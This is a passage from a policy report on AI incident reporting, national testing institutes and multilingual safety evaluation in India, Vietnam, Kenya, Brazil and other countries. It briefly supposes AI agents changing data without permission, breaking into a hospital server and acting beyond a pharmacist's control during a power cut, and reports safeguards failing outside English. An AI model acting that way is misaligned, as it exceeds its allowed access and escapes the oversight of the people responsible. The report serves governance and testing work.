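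If companies had to report every near miss, a ministry would overlook the important ones, because AI systems make minor errors constantly. A narrower rule would work better, such as requiring a report whenever an agent changes data on a system it had no permission to enter. The company wouldn't have to predict how much harm might have followed.

### Should failure to report carry a penalty?

India argues that reporting should carry no penalties because people hide mistakes when they expect punishment. A nurse who enters the wrong data into an AI tool, or a bank employee who trusts a bad recommendation, can easily keep quiet about it. If the purpose of a database is to learn how systems fail, many frank reports are more useful than a few edited by lawyers.

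Fear of liability can discourage reporting even where the fine is small. Article 28 of Vietnam's AI law requires organisations under inspection to hand over logs and other information that officials need to find the cause of an incident or decide who is liable. Reporting an incident promptly may therefore help an injured patient sue the company.

The case for voluntary reporting is much weaker when the developer is foreign. The incidents that governments most need to hear about are often the most embarrassing for the developer, such as an agent breaking into a hospital's server, and the developer may be the only one who knows about them. It might still report them out of conscience, or because it expects them to become public anyway, but a government shouldn't rely on this.

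A penalty has to be large enough to change a company's decision. If the fine for not reporting an incident were 200 million dong and a company expected to lose a $100,000 contract by disclosing it, hiding the incident would save the company more than $92,000, even if the authorities were certain to find out. The threat of suspension or criminal prosecution could make disclosure the better choice, as long as the company had operations in Vietnam to suspend or someone there to prosecute.

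A law could combine the two approaches by heavily penalising organisations that hide a serious incident and not fining those that report on time for what they admit. Hospital staff could still report minor problems voluntarily. None of the middle-income rules combines the approaches in this way. India's proposed database protects the person reporting but has no penalty for failing to report, and Vietnam's law has penalties but no stated protection for a company that reports in good faith.

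There is little evidence on which approach produces more reports of AI incidents. Schwab and colleagues warn against using the number of reports to measure the number of incidents when so many rules leave the trigger or deadline undefined. A country with many reports may have a clearer rule rather than more incidents.

### Putting the reports together

Under each reporting duty in Schwab and colleagues' survey, one organisation reports on its own model, product or service. No provision requires anyone to combine reports from different providers or compare failures across models. South Korea comes closest, because under its guidelines the financial supervisor should build an overall view of the AI used by the firms it supervises, but this view covers only one sector and relies on voluntary reports.

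Pooling incident reports matters most for failures that are rare in any one place. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in every 10,000 consultations, and a hospital uses it for 2,000 consultations a month. The hospital would see about one case every five months and might put it down to bad luck. Fifty such hospitals would see about ten cases a month between them, which is enough for an analyst to notice a pattern, but only if the hospitals pool their records.

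Public trackers fill only a little of the gap. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but Schwab and colleagues treat such figures as a sign that incidents are rising, not as a full count. If a hospital quietly corrects an altered allergy record, the incident is unlikely to appear in any tracker.

India's proposed database could bring reports from different sectors together. Vietnam may do so sooner, because its law requires serious-incident reports from every sector to go through one portal. But the law doesn't require officials to look for patterns in the reports, and it doesn't list incident reports among the information that the portal will publish. To find patterns, officials would also need reports in a common format, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research institute, recommends making mandatory. If one hospital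 writes "data error" and another describes the same kind of incident as "unauthorised change by AI agent", a search for either phrase will miss the other hospital's report. Countries would have the same problem if they later tried to share records.

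## National testing institutes and what local testing adds

A government that receives test results and incident reports needs people who can check them. If a supplier files a result showing that its chatbot is safe, officials can accept the result, pay someone to repeat the test, or run the test themselves. Few middle-income governments can run such tests yet.

### What a testing body needs

A body that tests AI models needs five things:

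- Staff. Technical tests call for people who know machine learning, coding and statistics. Deciding whether an answer is harmful also takes people who know the language and the subject, such as nurses or lawyers.
- Computing power, to run the models and score their answers.
- Access to models. Anyone can pay to send questions to most released models, and can download the open-weight ones. Testing a closed model before release, or with its safeguards switched off, requires the developer's agreement.
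- Test sets, which are collections of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the responses.
- A mandate that sets out what the body must test and who has to act on the results.

Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes shortages of most of these in developing countries. Dias interviewed 20 people who assess AI systems in Asia, Latin America and Africa, and many named a lack of computing power as a major obstacle. About 75% of the world's clusters of GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, are in the United States. Skilled people are also scarce, and many leave for better-paid work in richer countries.

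Dias estimates that evaluating a medium-sized or large model takes four to eight GPUs, and that the very largest models take dozens. These figures are rough because the brief takes them from MLPerf, a benchmark that measures how fast hardware trains and runs models. Broad surveys need much more. Stanford University's HELM project scored 30 models on seven measures, including accuracy, bias and toxicity. Fees for the closed models came to $38,001, and the open models took about 19,500 hours of GPU time. A body with eight GPUs running day and night would need about 100 days for the open models alone.

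A narrower test can be far cheaper than this suggests. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* that a project needing 50 million output tokens, at $10 per million, could cost $6,000 a month in fees. This appears to be an error, because 50 million tokens at that price cost $500, and $6,000 would cover a year of that monthly usage.

Suppose a team puts 1,000 questions to three models in five languages, which produces 15,000 answers. At 500 tokens each, the answers total 7.5 million tokens and cost $75. At two minutes per answer, marking them by hand takes 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Most of the budget would go to people who speak the languages, and an institute in London would have to pay for them too. Tests of AI agents cost more, because an agent may work on a single task for hours.

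### India's AI Safety Institute

India has the most developed plan for a testing body among the seven main countries. In January 2025 the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced an IndiaAI Safety Institute, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). The institute has a "hub and spoke" design, with a hub in the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme, and spokes at universities, research bodies and companies that take up individual projects.

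The design suits a country whose experts already work in universities, and it avoids the cost of a new laboratory. But research grants don't create a standing team. A professor funded to build a deepfake detector has no obligation to interrupt that work to test an important new model the week it comes out.

Sources from 2026 conflict on whether India's AI Safety Institute exists. In March the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as already working. In July a minister told parliament that it "is being established" (ANI, *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs*, 2026). In September Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported that the government had established it. A week later, Hindustan Times' opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) argued that India still needed one.

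The best source on the institute's status is probably Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer. Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reports that Shrivastava said in October that 13 projects were in place and that the mission would add more after the institute was formally constituted. So 21 months after the announcement, India had a funded research programme but had not yet formally constituted the institute.

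#### What the projects produce

The first eight projects cover topics such as reducing bias, protecting privacy and testing AI governance. One, at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, is on "machine unlearning", which removes the effect of harmful or incorrect training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. Trisha Ray, writing for the Atlantic Council before the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, singled out this work as a distinctive contribution. The second call for projects covered watermarking, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress testing and deepfake detection.

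Most of this work is research into tools. Stress testing comes closest to model evaluation. A deepfake detector examines a piece of content, so officials can't use it to learn what a particular model can do. The January announcement, the magazine and the minister's reply don't report a test of any named model.

Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said at the October conference where Shrivastava also spoke that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". That criticism is too harsh if it includes civil society. Dias describes how Tattle, an Indian non-profit, worked with Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists and others to write more than 1,000 test prompts on hate speech and sex-related crimes. But Tattle built on frameworks from MLCommons, an international benchmarking consortium, and the government's institute did not produce the work.

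#### Money, computing power and access

Dias gives India's initial allocation for AI trust and safety as roughly $2 million, and Brazil's as roughly $7 million. The institutes of richer governments received far more in 2025:

| Government | Allocation |
|---|---|
| United States | $82 million |
| United Kingdom | $65 million |
| European Union | $51 million |
| Canada | $36.5 million |
| Brazil (trust and safety in general) | About $7 million |
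| India (trust and safety in general) | About $2 million |

The comparison is loose because the Brazilian and Indian figures cover a field of work, while the others cover institutes. Still, the gap between Britain and India, more than thirty to one, is too large for that difference to explain.

The wider IndiaAI Mission has also spent less than planned. According to Takshashila's *India AI Mission* (2026), the government budgeted 20 billion rupees for the year to March 2026, later cut its estimate to 8 billion, and budgeted 10 billion for the following year. The 8 billion and 10 billion, plus the small amount spent in 2024–25, come to about 18% of the five-year allocation over three years. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the digital rights group Access Now told ThePrint that it was unclear how much of the money had gone to the safety institute.

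Computing power should be less of a problem. India has a shared national pool of more than 38,000 GPUs, according to FinTechBizNews' *AI Capabilities Fit To Local Languages, Use-Cases*, and is adding 20,000 more. Even a test that needed 50 GPUs would use just over a thousandth of the current pool. The institute's researchers would have to compete for time with companies building models, but the government can set the priorities.

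Access to the newest closed models is harder, because India can't provide it for itself. IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reported that in July 2026 India was in talks with the United States about joining Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. India wanted to use the model to test critical digital infrastructure. This would be valuable, but using a model to examine a power company's software is different from examining the model itself. An evaluator would also want to know how the model behaves when someone tries to misuse it, and might need permission to remove its safeguards.

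The January 2025 announcement also did not give the institute any power to demand access. It described research and cooperation with universities, companies and ministries. The institute could do good work on those terms, but a developer could refuse to let Indian researchers test an unreleased model.

### Kenya and the international network

Kenya is in nearly the opposite position. It belongs to the main international group of government testing bodies but has little testing capacity of its own.

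The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Dias notes that Kenya is the only developing country among them, even though India and China have dedicated institutes or agencies.

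Membership is therefore weak evidence that a country has an institute. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) credits Kenya with taking first steps by joining the network and setting up a regulatory sandbox at the Communications Authority to supervise new AI applications. Orembo argues that Kenya still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems and test independently. The paper doesn't mention a national testing institute, and Orembo, who sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, would probably know if one were operating.

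Membership in the network lets Kenyan officials learn methods from larger institutes and argue for tests in African languages, but it doesn't give them automatic access to unreleased models. Orembo explains that the institutes' access depends on voluntary arrangements with developers, so a developer can share a model with Britain's institute without agreeing to share it with Kenya.

### Institutes that promote AI

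Many governments have created AI bodies with no role in testing. In India, the parliamentary reply that described the safety institute as still being established also reported 58 approved AI centres of excellence and 543 data and AI labs. The labs will train students in skills such as preparing data. A testing body may eventually be able to hire some of these students, but nobody has asked the labs to check whether a model is safe.

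On 23 September 2026, Namibia's research commission opened a National Artificial Intelligence Institute organised around four gaps that the country's own assessment had found (Whitehead, 2026, *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps*). To count as a testing body, the institute would need people assigned to testing, models to test and a duty to report what they found.

Malaysia's National AI Office, launched in December 2024, coordinates policy and encourages adoption. An office like this can pay for tests or ask other agencies to run them, but it has a conflict of interest if it runs them itself, because a bad result may delay a project it is promoting.

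Indonesia has put some effort into training officials. Dias describes courses by the non-profit AI Safety Asia, lasting two days for directorate-level officials and four days for the managers who carry out AI policy. Four days is enough to learn what to ask a supplier and how to recognize an evasive answer, but not how to run an evaluation.

By Dias's figures, Brazil has more money for AI safety than India. It also has capable researchers outside government, and its pending AI bill would let regulators accredit private assessors. If the bill passes, Brazil could have a lot of testing without a national institute, especially for ordinary products. Private assessors would be less useful for frontier risk, because few would be hired to test for it. A bank might pay one to check its lending software, but no Brazilian customer has an obvious reason to pay for a test of whether a model helps with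 weapons.

### Regional and civil society networks

Several networks aim to share testing between countries. ASEAN's leaders backed an AI Safety Network in October 2025. The region's languages, about 1,200 in all, are a strong practical reason to divide the work, but a declaration doesn't provide testers or test sets.

Singapore has organised more concrete work with firms in the region. In a 2025 pilot, it paired 17 organisations using AI with 16 testing specialists, some of them from other ASEAN countries. According to Dias, the pilot showed how much a test depends on how the product is used. An error rate that is tolerable in a customer service chatbot may be too high in a clinic.

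The Global South AI Safety Research Network is a different kind of group, made up of research and civil society organisations. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre at IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance and ITS Rio in Brazil. They launched it in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 and announced five projects for the following year, as recorded in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026):

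- benchmarks for AI in several languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, to support incident reporting
- guidance for governments buying AI
- better evaluation methods, starting with effects on labour markets
- an assessment of whether AI tools meet the needs of doctors and other health workers.

The network described these as plans at its launch, so its value depends on what it publishes. Because it is independent, it can criticise governments as well as companies, and it doesn't have to wait for a ministry to set up an institute. But it can't order a developer to hand over a model or stop a hospital from using one.

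At the launch, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras pointed out that several safety networks were starting at once, including in Africa, in China and through the United Nations. Ravindran wanted them to coordinate instead of competing. The concern is reasonable, because the same few specialists could spend much of their time attending the different networks' meetings.

### What tests in other languages find

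Most developers test their models mainly in English, although fewer than a fifth of the world's people speak it. A safeguard that works in English may fail in another language because the model's training data contained less of that language, or because the safeguard's developers never tested it in that language.

The international network ran a joint testing exercise, led by Singapore, in early 2025. Participants tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards.

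The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and they tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The testers also compared marking by people with marking by another AI model, and found that the reliability of automated marking varied too. This is a problem for anyone hoping to use automated marking to test hundreds of languages cheaply. If the marking model is weak in Kiswahili, it may approve an unsafe answer, and the testers will then wrongly report that the safeguard worked.

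Both models date from 2024, so the results are poor evidence about the safety of current models. They are more useful as evidence about how to test models, since the testers concluded that translations need to fit the local culture and that human markers need clearer instructions.

A later joint exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents in different languages. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. The participants ran open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. They focused on problems in the tests rather than on comparing the models, so the exercise offers little basis for ranking agents or languages by safety. Kenya took part in both exercises, which gave it practical experience that its own budget might not have paid for.

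#### Meaning and local knowledge

A fluent translation can still contain a dangerous error. At the network's launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman whose waters have broken. In some local languages the usual phrase translates literally as "thrown away water", and a system that relied on that translation could miss an emergency. Orembo reports that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI similarly found that machines have mistranslated "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

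An evaluator abroad could find such errors but would first need to know which phrases to try, and a local midwife could probably list twenty of them in an afternoon.

Tests for bias also have to change from country to country. A widely used English test covers categories such as race, age, disability and religion but leaves out caste. Dias describes how evaluators adapted it for India. They went through the questions by hand, removing or rewriting some and adding others. After people checked that the questions made sense in India, the team machine-translated them into seven Indian languages and human translators corrected the results. The team also had to develop new measures before it could test any models. Most of this work would have been very difficult for people who didn't know India.

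#### Conditions outside the model

Other failures depend on where people use a system. Orembo separates "model risks", such as deception or help with cyberattacks, from "deployment risks", such as exclusion from credit or automated welfare decisions that nobody can appeal. A model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause the second kind of harm.

Ireri and colleagues also note that only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and that the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, against the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary. An AI medical assistant that is safe in trials because a doctor reviews its advice may be dangerous in a clinic with one nurse and frequent power cuts, even if its answers are identical. A test that looks only at the answers would not detect this difference in safety.

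In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary health clinics in Rwanda and other African countries, so what local testing adds is already a practical question.

Good local tests often need local data, which privacy law can make hard to use. Dias says that AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, had to use expensive techniques that keep data on local devices because data protection rules did not allow simple anonymisation. Collecting new data also takes time, and Ireri and colleagues acknowledge that a very accurate local test may be ready only after a government has deployed the system.

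### The New Delhi commitments

Developers could do more of this testing themselves. On 19 February 2026, at the AI summit in New Delhi, major AI companies made two voluntary promises, known as the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. One was to share data on how people use their models, and the other concerned benchmarks of how well the models perform in different languages. Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission, who helped arrange the commitments, called them "a huge achievement".

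The usage data could help a small testing body decide what to test first. If it showed that many people in Kenya were asking a chatbot about medicines for children, Kenyan evaluators could start there. How much it helps depends on how detailed it is, since a company could share only national totals that reveal almost nothing about risky uses.

The promise on languages is weaker as a safety measure, because a model can perform well in a language without being safe in it. A model that scores well on a Hindi reading test may still give harmful help to someone who asks for it in Hindi, and its better grasp of the language could even make that help more useful. A company could therefore publish good results in twenty languages without showing that its safeguards work in any of them.

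Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, one of the companies involved, said at the network's launch that the hard part would be extending careful, community-led evaluation to thousands of languages and keeping it going. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant said that "there is no penalty of not being safe", which is also true of these voluntary commitments.

### A threshold for severe harm in Africa

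Choosing which risks to test for also requires deciding how bad an outcome must be to count as severe. Ireri and colleagues argue that developers' thresholds are too high for most African economies. They propose counting an AI risk as severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause losses equal to 5% of a country's annual gross domestic product (GDP).

| Source of threshold | Deaths or serious injuries | Economic loss |
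|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| Ireri and colleagues | Thousands | 5% of the country's annual GDP |

A loss of $200 billion illustrates the argument for a threshold relative to GDP. It would be about 6% of a year's output for Britain, which has a GDP of about $3.6 trillion, but more than a year's output for Kenya, which has a GDP of about $130 billion. A threshold of 5% of GDP would be $6.5 billion for Kenya and about $41 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy.

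A relative threshold isn't always stricter, though. Once a country's GDP is above $20 billion, 5% of it exceeds the $1 billion threshold in the two American laws. A $3 billion disaster in Kenya would meet those laws' threshold for economic loss but not the African one.

The threshold for deaths is also less sensitive to a country's size than the economic one. Two thousand deaths would be terrible in Nigeria, but in São Tomé and Príncipe they would be nearly 1% of the population. Ireri and colleagues do adjust for speed, by counting hundreds of deaths within weeks as well as thousands over months.

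They based these numbers partly on recent African disasters, but one of their examples doesn't seem to meet them. Burundi's 2015 political crisis killed an estimated 700 to 1,000 people within a year, which is fewer than thousands over months, and the estimate doesn't show whether hundreds died within weeks. They accept that the threshold may need adjusting if it misses extreme cases.

The definition also requires that the harm be sudden and that it would not have happened without frontier AI. The second condition could be hard to apply. If an armed group used AI to write propaganda before a massacre, investigators might never establish whether the massacre would have happened anyway.

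The first condition excludes much of what worries Orembo, who writes about the "slow violence" of credit and welfare systems that gradually shut people out. Ireri and colleagues argue that such harms need different methods, without denying that they matter. Excluding them is defensible for a team designing tests for catastrophes, but a national institute that adopted the definition as its whole mandate would neglect the failures its citizens are most likely to encounter.

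### Working out what to test

A threshold sets how severe a harm must be, but evaluators still have to work out how AI could cause it, which is called threat modelling. Ireri and colleagues divide each risk into a hazard (the source of danger), a vulnerability (the weakness that lets the danger do harm) and exposure (the extent to which people or systems are within its reach). The hazard may be the same everywhere, but vulnerability and exposure depend heavily on the country.

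They match several existing methods to conditions that are common in Africa:

| Condition | Suggested method | What evaluators do |
|---|---|---|
| Little money | Reference class forecasting | Look at what happened in similar past events, then adjust for what is new about AI |
| Poor internet access | Scenario planning | Imagine several plausible futures, including AI-written disinformation that spreads by radio or text message |
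| Few technical experts | Structured expert elicitation | Ask experts for probabilities and give more weight to those who did well on test questions |
| Weak state institutions | System-theoretic process analysis | Trace who or what controls a system, and look for ways that control could fail |
| Armed conflict | Hybrid threat modelling | Combine methods to study how AI could worsen existing grievances and divisions |

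In expert elicitation, AI specialists, who may be abroad, can estimate what a model will be able to do. Local health officials or conflict analysts can then estimate what would happen if someone used that ability in their country. With the work divided this way, a government would need only a few AI specialists of its own, although the estimates would still depend on whom it accepts as an expert.

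Suppose a health ministry uses an AI agent to move malaria drugs between clinics, and a pharmacist in each district can cancel a transfer. In a system-theoretic process analysis, analysts would start with the pharmacist's control over the agent and ask when it would fail. It would fail in a power cut if the agent kept working on a server elsewhere while the pharmacist couldn't see what it was doing. Testing the model's knowledge of malaria wouldn't reveal this problem. Once the ministry knew about it, it could require the agent to stop large transfers whenever it loses contact with the district.

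The paper offers these methods as a starting point and doesn't run any evaluations, so it can't show that they find risks other institutes have missed. It also acknowledges that its focus on how existing dangers could be made worse leaves out entirely new ones.

Some of its advice on saving money also needs care. It suggests compressing large open models to run on cheaper hardware, but compression can change how a model behaves, so evaluators should repeat important tests on the full version. It also suggests applying for grants of computing power from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That may be the only affordable option for some researchers, but a team that depends on a developer for future computing power has a reason to soften its findings about that developer's models.

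### Would a few large institutes do better?

There is a good argument for leaving most testing to a few large institutes. A model that can help someone make a pathogen in London can do the same in Nairobi, so one competent test should be enough. Testers need rare expertise and secure facilities, and developers are more likely to share unreleased models with two or three trusted institutes than with fifty. A country with $2 million to spend would repeat the work badly and learn very little.

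Ireri and colleagues strengthen this argument in one respect. They looked for forms of AI misalignment (a model's failure to follow people's intentions) unique to Africa and concluded that there probably aren't any, because developers everywhere use the same training methods and types of model. African conditions are more likely to expose a general fault that tests elsewhere had not triggered.

Models also need to be tested in African conditions. A large institute can establish that a model has a dangerous capability, but it can't assume that a safeguard that blocks a request in English also blocks it in Hausa. Masakhane, a group that works on African languages, covers 50 of the more than 2,000 documented on the continent, so testers are unlikely to duplicate each other's work.

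The objection is therefore strong for tests of dangerous capabilities but weak for tests of languages, local products and working conditions. A small institute could use free software from a large one, such as the British institute's Inspect, and put nearly all its effort into writing questions, translating them and marking the answers. Its findings would also be useful abroad, because anyone with a translation program can get around a safeguard that fails in Kiswahili.

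Orembo doubts that all 54 African countries could build sophisticated institutes and suggests a regional one under the African Union. A regional institute would make sense for expensive equipment and for negotiating with developers, who could more easily ignore a single small country. But it would still need people in each country who know how nurses there describe symptoms and what happens when the power fails.

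Some duplicate testing is worth paying for. In the network's language exercise, people and AI models sometimes marked the same answers differently. A second team that speaks the language may find that the first result was wrong, which matters when a safety decision depends on it.

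## Why the gaps exist

A government without an incident rule or a testing institute may be unable to afford one. It may also care more about growth, have yielded to lobbying, or have a good bill stuck in committee. A useful explanation has to fit the countries that have a provision as well as those that don't. There are only about twenty countries to compare, and several causes often operate in the same country, so it is easier to show that an explanation is incomplete than to prove it right.

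### Money and staff

Richer countries often lack incident-reporting rules too, which suggests that missing rules are not mainly a result of poverty. In the survey by Schwab and colleagues, three of the six middle-income countries (Nigeria, Peru and South Africa) have no duty to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. Neither do five of the fourteen high-income jurisdictions: Canada, Chile, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany have only the duties that come from EU law. If they are counted as having no duty of their own, the high-income share is also half.

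Canada has a body that evaluates AI, and the UAE has a financial supervisor with real power over banks. Either body could receive incident reports, but neither government requires anyone to send them.

A reporting duty is easy to write into law, but someone has to read the reports, so a poor government might avoid creating duties it can't enforce. This explanation fits Kenya and Nigeria poorly, because both have drafted demanding bills and plan to have accredited private auditors do much of the checking.

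Money matters much more for testing capacity, since computing power and specialists are expensive, but it is only part of the problem. India cut its spending estimate for the national AI programme by more than half in one year, which means money budgeted for AI was going unspent while its safety institute was slow to form.

South Africa apparently released its draft AI policy without checking the citations. Cabinet approved the draft for public comment in March 2026, with comments due by 10 June. According to ITWeb, the news outlet News24 then found that several of the academic journals cited in the draft were "completely fictitious". The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. In the official statement, published by SAnews, he said the most plausible explanation was that "AI-generated citations were included without proper verification", and promised consequences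 for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance.

One person could have checked the reference list in a day or two, so this was a failure of procedure more than of funding. The draft passed through both the department and Cabinet. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that Malatsi later said in defence that the minister's side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback from the first draft onwards. That feedback evidently covered the policy's content but did not include checking the sources.

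The mistake has caused a long delay. *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in October that the new draft would stay private until Cabinet approved it for comment, so the public will see it at least nine months after the original consultation was due to close. Nothing in the official statement suggests that the government withdrew the draft because of lobbying or a dispute about safety. South Africa's lack of any current provision is therefore poor evidence of what its government thinks about AI risk.

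### Priority for growth

In 2026, Ethiopia's state broadcaster ran remarks by the prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, under the headline "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". Iluobe and Selvan quote it at the start of their paper, and it reflects a common view among governments that missing out on AI is more worrying than AI itself.

The plans do prioritize development, but that can't explain much by itself. Iluobe and Selvan rated every national strategy they assessed "High" on development, so this priority can't account for differences in how countries treat safety.

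Strategies with a more optimistic tone tended to score lower on safety. Three of the four that Iluobe and Selvan called "Enthusiastic" scored "Low" on safety, compared with three of the seven "Instrumental" ones, which treat AI as a tool that needs managing. Neither of the two "Cautious" strategies, from Morocco and South Africa, scored "Low". This fits the idea that optimism leads governments to say less about safety, but the same readers judged tone and safety from the same documents. A strategy that discusses risk at length will seem more cautious, so the two scores partly measure the same thing.

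Rich countries make similar choices. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that Canada was unlikely to adopt a general AI law, and that it preferred sector-by-sector rules because it prioritises commercialising AI. So a country doesn't have to be poor to prioritise growth, though the urgency may be greater in Ethiopia than in Canada.

Vietnam also wants a large AI industry, but it still passed a binding law. Its priority for growth shows more in the law's content, which helps start-ups with assessment costs and places no duties on general-purpose models. Governments that want growth sometimes regulate AI, but they seem to look for ways to make the rules cheaper for companies.

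### No frontier developer at home

Each of the twenty jurisdictions in the survey has to govern models built by companies "it cannot license or tax", as Schwab and colleagues put it. We would therefore expect governments to regulate organizations under their authority, such as local banks, hospitals, courts and online platforms.

Most of the cases fit this explanation. Brazil's binding rules apply to its courts and to people who distribute election material, and India's apply to online intermediaries. The EU and South Korea are exceptions because they place binding duties on model developers. Few developers would want to leave the EU market. South Korea's market is much smaller, so a country doesn't need Europe's size to legislate such duties, though it may struggle to enforce them against foreign companies.

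The lack of a domestic frontier developer doesn't explain every gap, since some also appear in the law of California, where several of the leading developers are based. Gomez and colleagues, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, compared California's SB 53 with the EU's AI Act. They found that neither regime combines related incidents that are individually too small to report, requires reports of near misses, or allows an incident to be escalated on the grounds that its harm would be irreversible.

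#### Access to models

A related explanation is lack of access to models. An Indian or Kenyan team can't test an unreleased model, or a closed one with its safeguards removed. But this doesn't explain the missing tests of ordinary products, because a health ministry doesn't need the developer's permission to test a triage tool before buying it.

Access also doesn't give a testing body power over developers. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models that companies submit voluntarily, but it has no statutory mandate and can't make a company change a model. Eleven jurisdictions in the survey have an evaluation body, but only the EU's has the power to act on what it finds. India's safety institute has no enforcement powers, so although better access would improve its research, developers could still ignore the results.

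### Borrowed templates and familiar harms

Many drafters started from the EU's AI Act. Covington's *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024) describes the Brazilian bill as modelled on it, and a Chilean expert told Schwab and colleagues much the same about Chile's bill. If governments copied only the parts they knew about, the gaps might be the parts they missed.

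Vietnam's drafters wrote duties for general-purpose models and then removed them, so ignorance can't explain the omission. Schwab and colleagues reach a similar conclusion more generally. Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions they studied define general-purpose AI or a type of it, but few attach binding duties to the definition.

A borrowed template can also make a bill harder to pass. The Chilean expert said that universities, companies and civil society groups all opposed the EU-style text at public hearings. The government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

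Readiness assessments, which score how prepared a country is for AI, could influence plans in a similar way, because officials have a reason to fix what they measure and neglect what they leave out. Namibia organised its new AI institute around four gaps its own assessment had found, which makes this plausible. But one institute is very little evidence, and it doesn't show that the assessment caused Namibia to leave anything out.

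#### Harms that already have a regulator

Iluobe and Selvan offer a more practical explanation. Disinformation, bias and privacy violations fit into existing laws and have identifiable victims, and deepfakes often target politicians themselves. Loss of control and the concentration of power are more diffuse and uncertain, and an official who worries about them may have no obvious rule to propose.

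Countries tend to have AI rules where existing institutions or laws already covered the subject, and this pattern holds across a wide range of cases. Nearly four in five of the 144 bodies that Schwab and colleagues identified existed before they took on work related to AI. Prohibitions are most common where criminal law or online safety law already covered the same conduct. Peru's one area of coverage is a criminal statute, and Brazil's electoral court already supervised campaign material before AI could be used to fake it. Britain and Australia are much richer, but their binding rules also come entirely from existing fields of regulation.

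India's response to Claude Mythos Preview also fits this explanation. India already had an agency that handled hacking, CERT-In, which responded within weeks. No Indian agency has an equivalent routine for a chatbot that could help someone make a pathogen. The explanation is weaker for incident reporting, since hospitals and banks already report other kinds of failure and many governments still haven't added AI failures to what they must report.

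### Brazil's bill and company pressure

Brazil's AI bill, which dates from 2023, offers the fullest record of what companies asked for. A temporary Senate committee extended its own deadline five times before it finished the text on 5 December 2024, even though the bill was, according to Covington, a priority for both the leaders of Congress and President Lula's government. Covington also reports that the text incorporated 85 amendments.

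Companies won some changes shortly before the vote. On 28 November the senator in charge of the text moved away from stricter duties for high-risk activities, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*. At the request of the National Confederation of Industries, the senator also removed protections for workers, including provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in assessing effects on fundamental rights. Data Privacy Brasil is not a neutral source, because it campaigned against these changes, but it specifies what changed and who asked for it. A report from the Rainforest Journalism Fund also attributes several revisions to lobbying by the private sector, including large technology companies.

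The software association ABES still wasn't satisfied. In BNamericas' *Brazil’s AI bill ready for vote*, it called the text "even more prescriptive and restrictive" than the EU's rules and complained that the bill regulated the technology instead of its use. It proposed applying the law only to systems of high or excessive risk and to general-purpose models, which would have exempted most ordinary software. Brazilian software companies may have been willing to keep general-purpose models in the law because they mostly buy them from others.

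Company pressure weakened the Brazilian bill but didn't remove its safety requirements. The version the Senate approved still requires providers to assess severe risks, evaluate their systems and report serious incidents. None of those duties applies yet because the Chamber of Deputies hasn't voted.

#### Trade and American politics

Within two months of the Senate vote, Donald Trump took office in the United States and revoked the previous president's order on AI (Martins, 2025, *Brazil’s AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump*). Brazilian legislators then had to consider how the US government might react to rules for American companies.

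This may have slowed the bill, but the five extended deadlines came before Trump took office. The Chamber has also been willing to regulate large technology companies. In early December 2026 it passed a bill on competition in digital markets, and its president, Hugo Motta, said such a fast-changing market "needs clear rules" (Câmara dos Deputados, *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*). Fear of American companies would have been a reason to delay that bill too.

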